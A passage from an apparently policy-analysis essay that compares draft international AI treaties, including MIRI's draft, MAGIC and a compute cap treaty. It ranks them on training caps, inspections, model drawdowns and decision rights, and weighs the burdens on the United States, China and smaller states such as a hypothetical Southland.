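| Compute cap treaty | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| MAGIC | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| *A Narrow Path*, national phase | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Three drafts have the same headline cap of 10^24 FLOP, so their order depends on their other provisions. MIRI's draft comes first because it also limits further training of old models and research on better methods. MAGIC comes third because the leading states could still take part in larger projects through the consortium.

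The conditional treaty ranks last on caps but second on inspections. It lets a company train a very large model, but public evaluators would examine the model's inner workings during training. An American company might prefer a simple ban on some projects to foreign officials inspecting all of them, particularly if the ban also applied to its competitors.

The compute cap treaty ranks first for drawdowns because it takes away models that people already use. MIRI's draft could overtake it if the owners of large data centres often had to switch off chips that inspectors could not verify. The compute cap treaty's first place also depends on governments being honest about giving up banned models. It ranks only fourth for inspections, so a government that secretly kept a copy would have little reason to expect an inspection.

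The ranking on decisions is the least certain. MAGIC is first because an international body would set the limit and run the only advanced laboratory, but a voting rule that favoured the largest contributors would lower its rank. MIRI's draft is second because each leading state would need the other's consent for its own training runs above 10^22 FLOP. But neither would lose any control to the rest of the world, so if the ranking counted only power that passes to non-leading states, MIRI's draft would rank last alongside the national phase of *A Narrow Path*.

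The conditional treaty would move up if the whole network of institutes voted on each halt, and down if each institute judged its own country's models. The compute cap treaty would also move up once its agency existed, because the agency could change the cap.

Of the two middle-power plans, the European one would rank first among all the drafts on decisions if the leading states joined. It would probably rank near the top on drawdowns too, since frontier chips would have to move to shared sites. The other, a trade bloc, would match MIRI's draft on caps and inspections if it used MIRI's articles, but its members would make the political decisions together.

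### Where the United States and China change places

A cap of 10^24 FLOP on training runs would, by itself, burden the United States more than China. China may lose more if a draft also restricts research, because Chinese companies have relied on efficient methods to make up for the chips they cannot buy. MIRI's draft does both, and which country it burdens more depends on whether the AI race would have been decided by access to chips or by research into better methods.

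Inspections would take up more time in the United States, where most of the chips are. China would face a greater risk of an embarrassing discovery, since its government may not know where all the smuggled chips have gone. The burden could therefore be heavier for China in the first year, when governments have to find and declare everything, and heavier for the United States in a routine year.

Under the compute cap treaty's ban on existing models, American companies would lose more revenue, and their compliance would be easy to check. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in a day. Several leading Chinese models are public, so copies would survive on thousands of computers even if Beijing ordered them deleted. China would have the same legal duty as the United States but would be less able to carry it out, and might lose less in practice.

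The burden reverses most clearly in decision-making. MIRI's draft gives China equal standing with the United States, which has about seven times as much computing power, so the United States gives up more. Under the conditional treaty, the United States already has a body in the institute network, while China would first have to choose one and have it accepted. Forethought's share plan favours the United States much more strongly. A Chinese negotiator who cared mainly about status would probably start from MIRI's draft, and an American one from Forethought's.

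### Whether a cap below the frontier answers the entrenchment charge

A cap below the frontier stops the leaders from pulling further ahead with new models, but on its own it does nothing about the models they already have.

Before any cap, the largest known training run is 50,000 times the size of Southland's. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Southland can close most of that gap, but a retained model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP still used 500 times as much compute as Southland may legally use for a new one. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a new model trained at the cap would match the retained one after about 5.7 years (ln 500 ÷ ln 3).

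The drafts are designed to keep new models from becoming more capable as algorithms improve. Governments can lower the cap with each improvement, so that new models stay about as capable as those trained with 10^24 FLOP today, or they can stop the improvements, as MIRI's draft tries to do. Either way, the old model keeps its advantage, and this part of the lead lasts for as long as the rule works and the owner can run the model.

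Scher and colleagues cite precedents for both a cap and a drawdown. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which restricted new designs but left existing warheads in place. The 1991 START treaty required each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. On AI models, MIRI's draft resembles the 1974 agreement and the compute cap treaty resembles START.

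The compute cap treaty is therefore the best answer to the complaint that the leaders would stay ahead, provided they really delete their models. MIRI's draft and MAGIC stop the lead from growing but do not remove it. The national phase of *A Narrow Path* might only delay the leaders while they wait for licences, and the conditional treaty lets them pull further ahead until the halt.

No draft fully answers the complaint that other states could not grow rich the way the leaders did. Southland could never legally train on its own the kind of model that made Northland rich. Defenders of a cap can reply that a state has no right to repeat a dangerous experiment just because another state did it without harm, and that Northland may not train more powerful models either. This reply is good if models near today's frontier are already close to being dangerous. It is weaker if they are safe and useful,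 because Southland then gives up making a harmless product that Northland may keep selling.

The charge should also be weighed against the alternative of having no agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that on the present course, if anyone controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would have power over everyone else. Southland would have no vote in that outcome either. For a government that believes this, a frozen gap of 500 to 1 is far better than a race it is certain to lose. A government that expects AI to remain an ordinary technology has less reason to accept the gap, since it could hope to catch up by buying and copying.

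### What vetoes and retained chips add

Of the five main drafts, only MIRI's gives named states a veto. Under the compute cap treaty, the United States and China can block the UN Security Council from punishing them, but that does not let them change the cap for everyone else. The decision rules in MAGIC and the conditional treaty are too incomplete to judge.

Under MIRI's draft, either leading country could veto the other's attempts to loosen the rules, which also protects Southland. A veto therefore does not by itself favour the leaders' companies. The claim that vetoes revive the entrenchment charge is only partly right, because most of the harm comes from Southland having no vote when the two leaders agree.

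A stronger objection, which applies to all five drafts, is that if an agreement collapsed, those who had kept the most chips could return to the frontier much sooner than others who had obeyed the same cap. xAI's Colossus has 200,000 chips. If each ran at the speed of an H100 and achieved 40% of its maximum, Colossus could repeat a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days. A Southland university with a hundred H100s would need almost 400 years.

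This difference would influence negotiations long before any state left. A leading state could threaten to withdraw whenever a vote or an inspection went against it, and others would take the threat seriously. Only MIRI's draft addresses this, by requiring a state that leaves to give up its large clusters. If the rule worked, it would remove most of the leaders' advantage.

The rule does not apply when an agreement ends because it has succeeded. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might lift the restrictions after researchers had solved problems in controlling AI for several years running and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. No state would then be withdrawing, so none would have to give up chips, and the United States would start again with most of the chips.

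Another of their possible conditions is a cautious AI project under global monitoring. If that project were the only one allowed to go further, owning chips would matter less, and states would compete for control of the project instead. The fifteen articles contain no rule for sharing that control. The United States and China could add one through the amendment procedure without any other party's consent.
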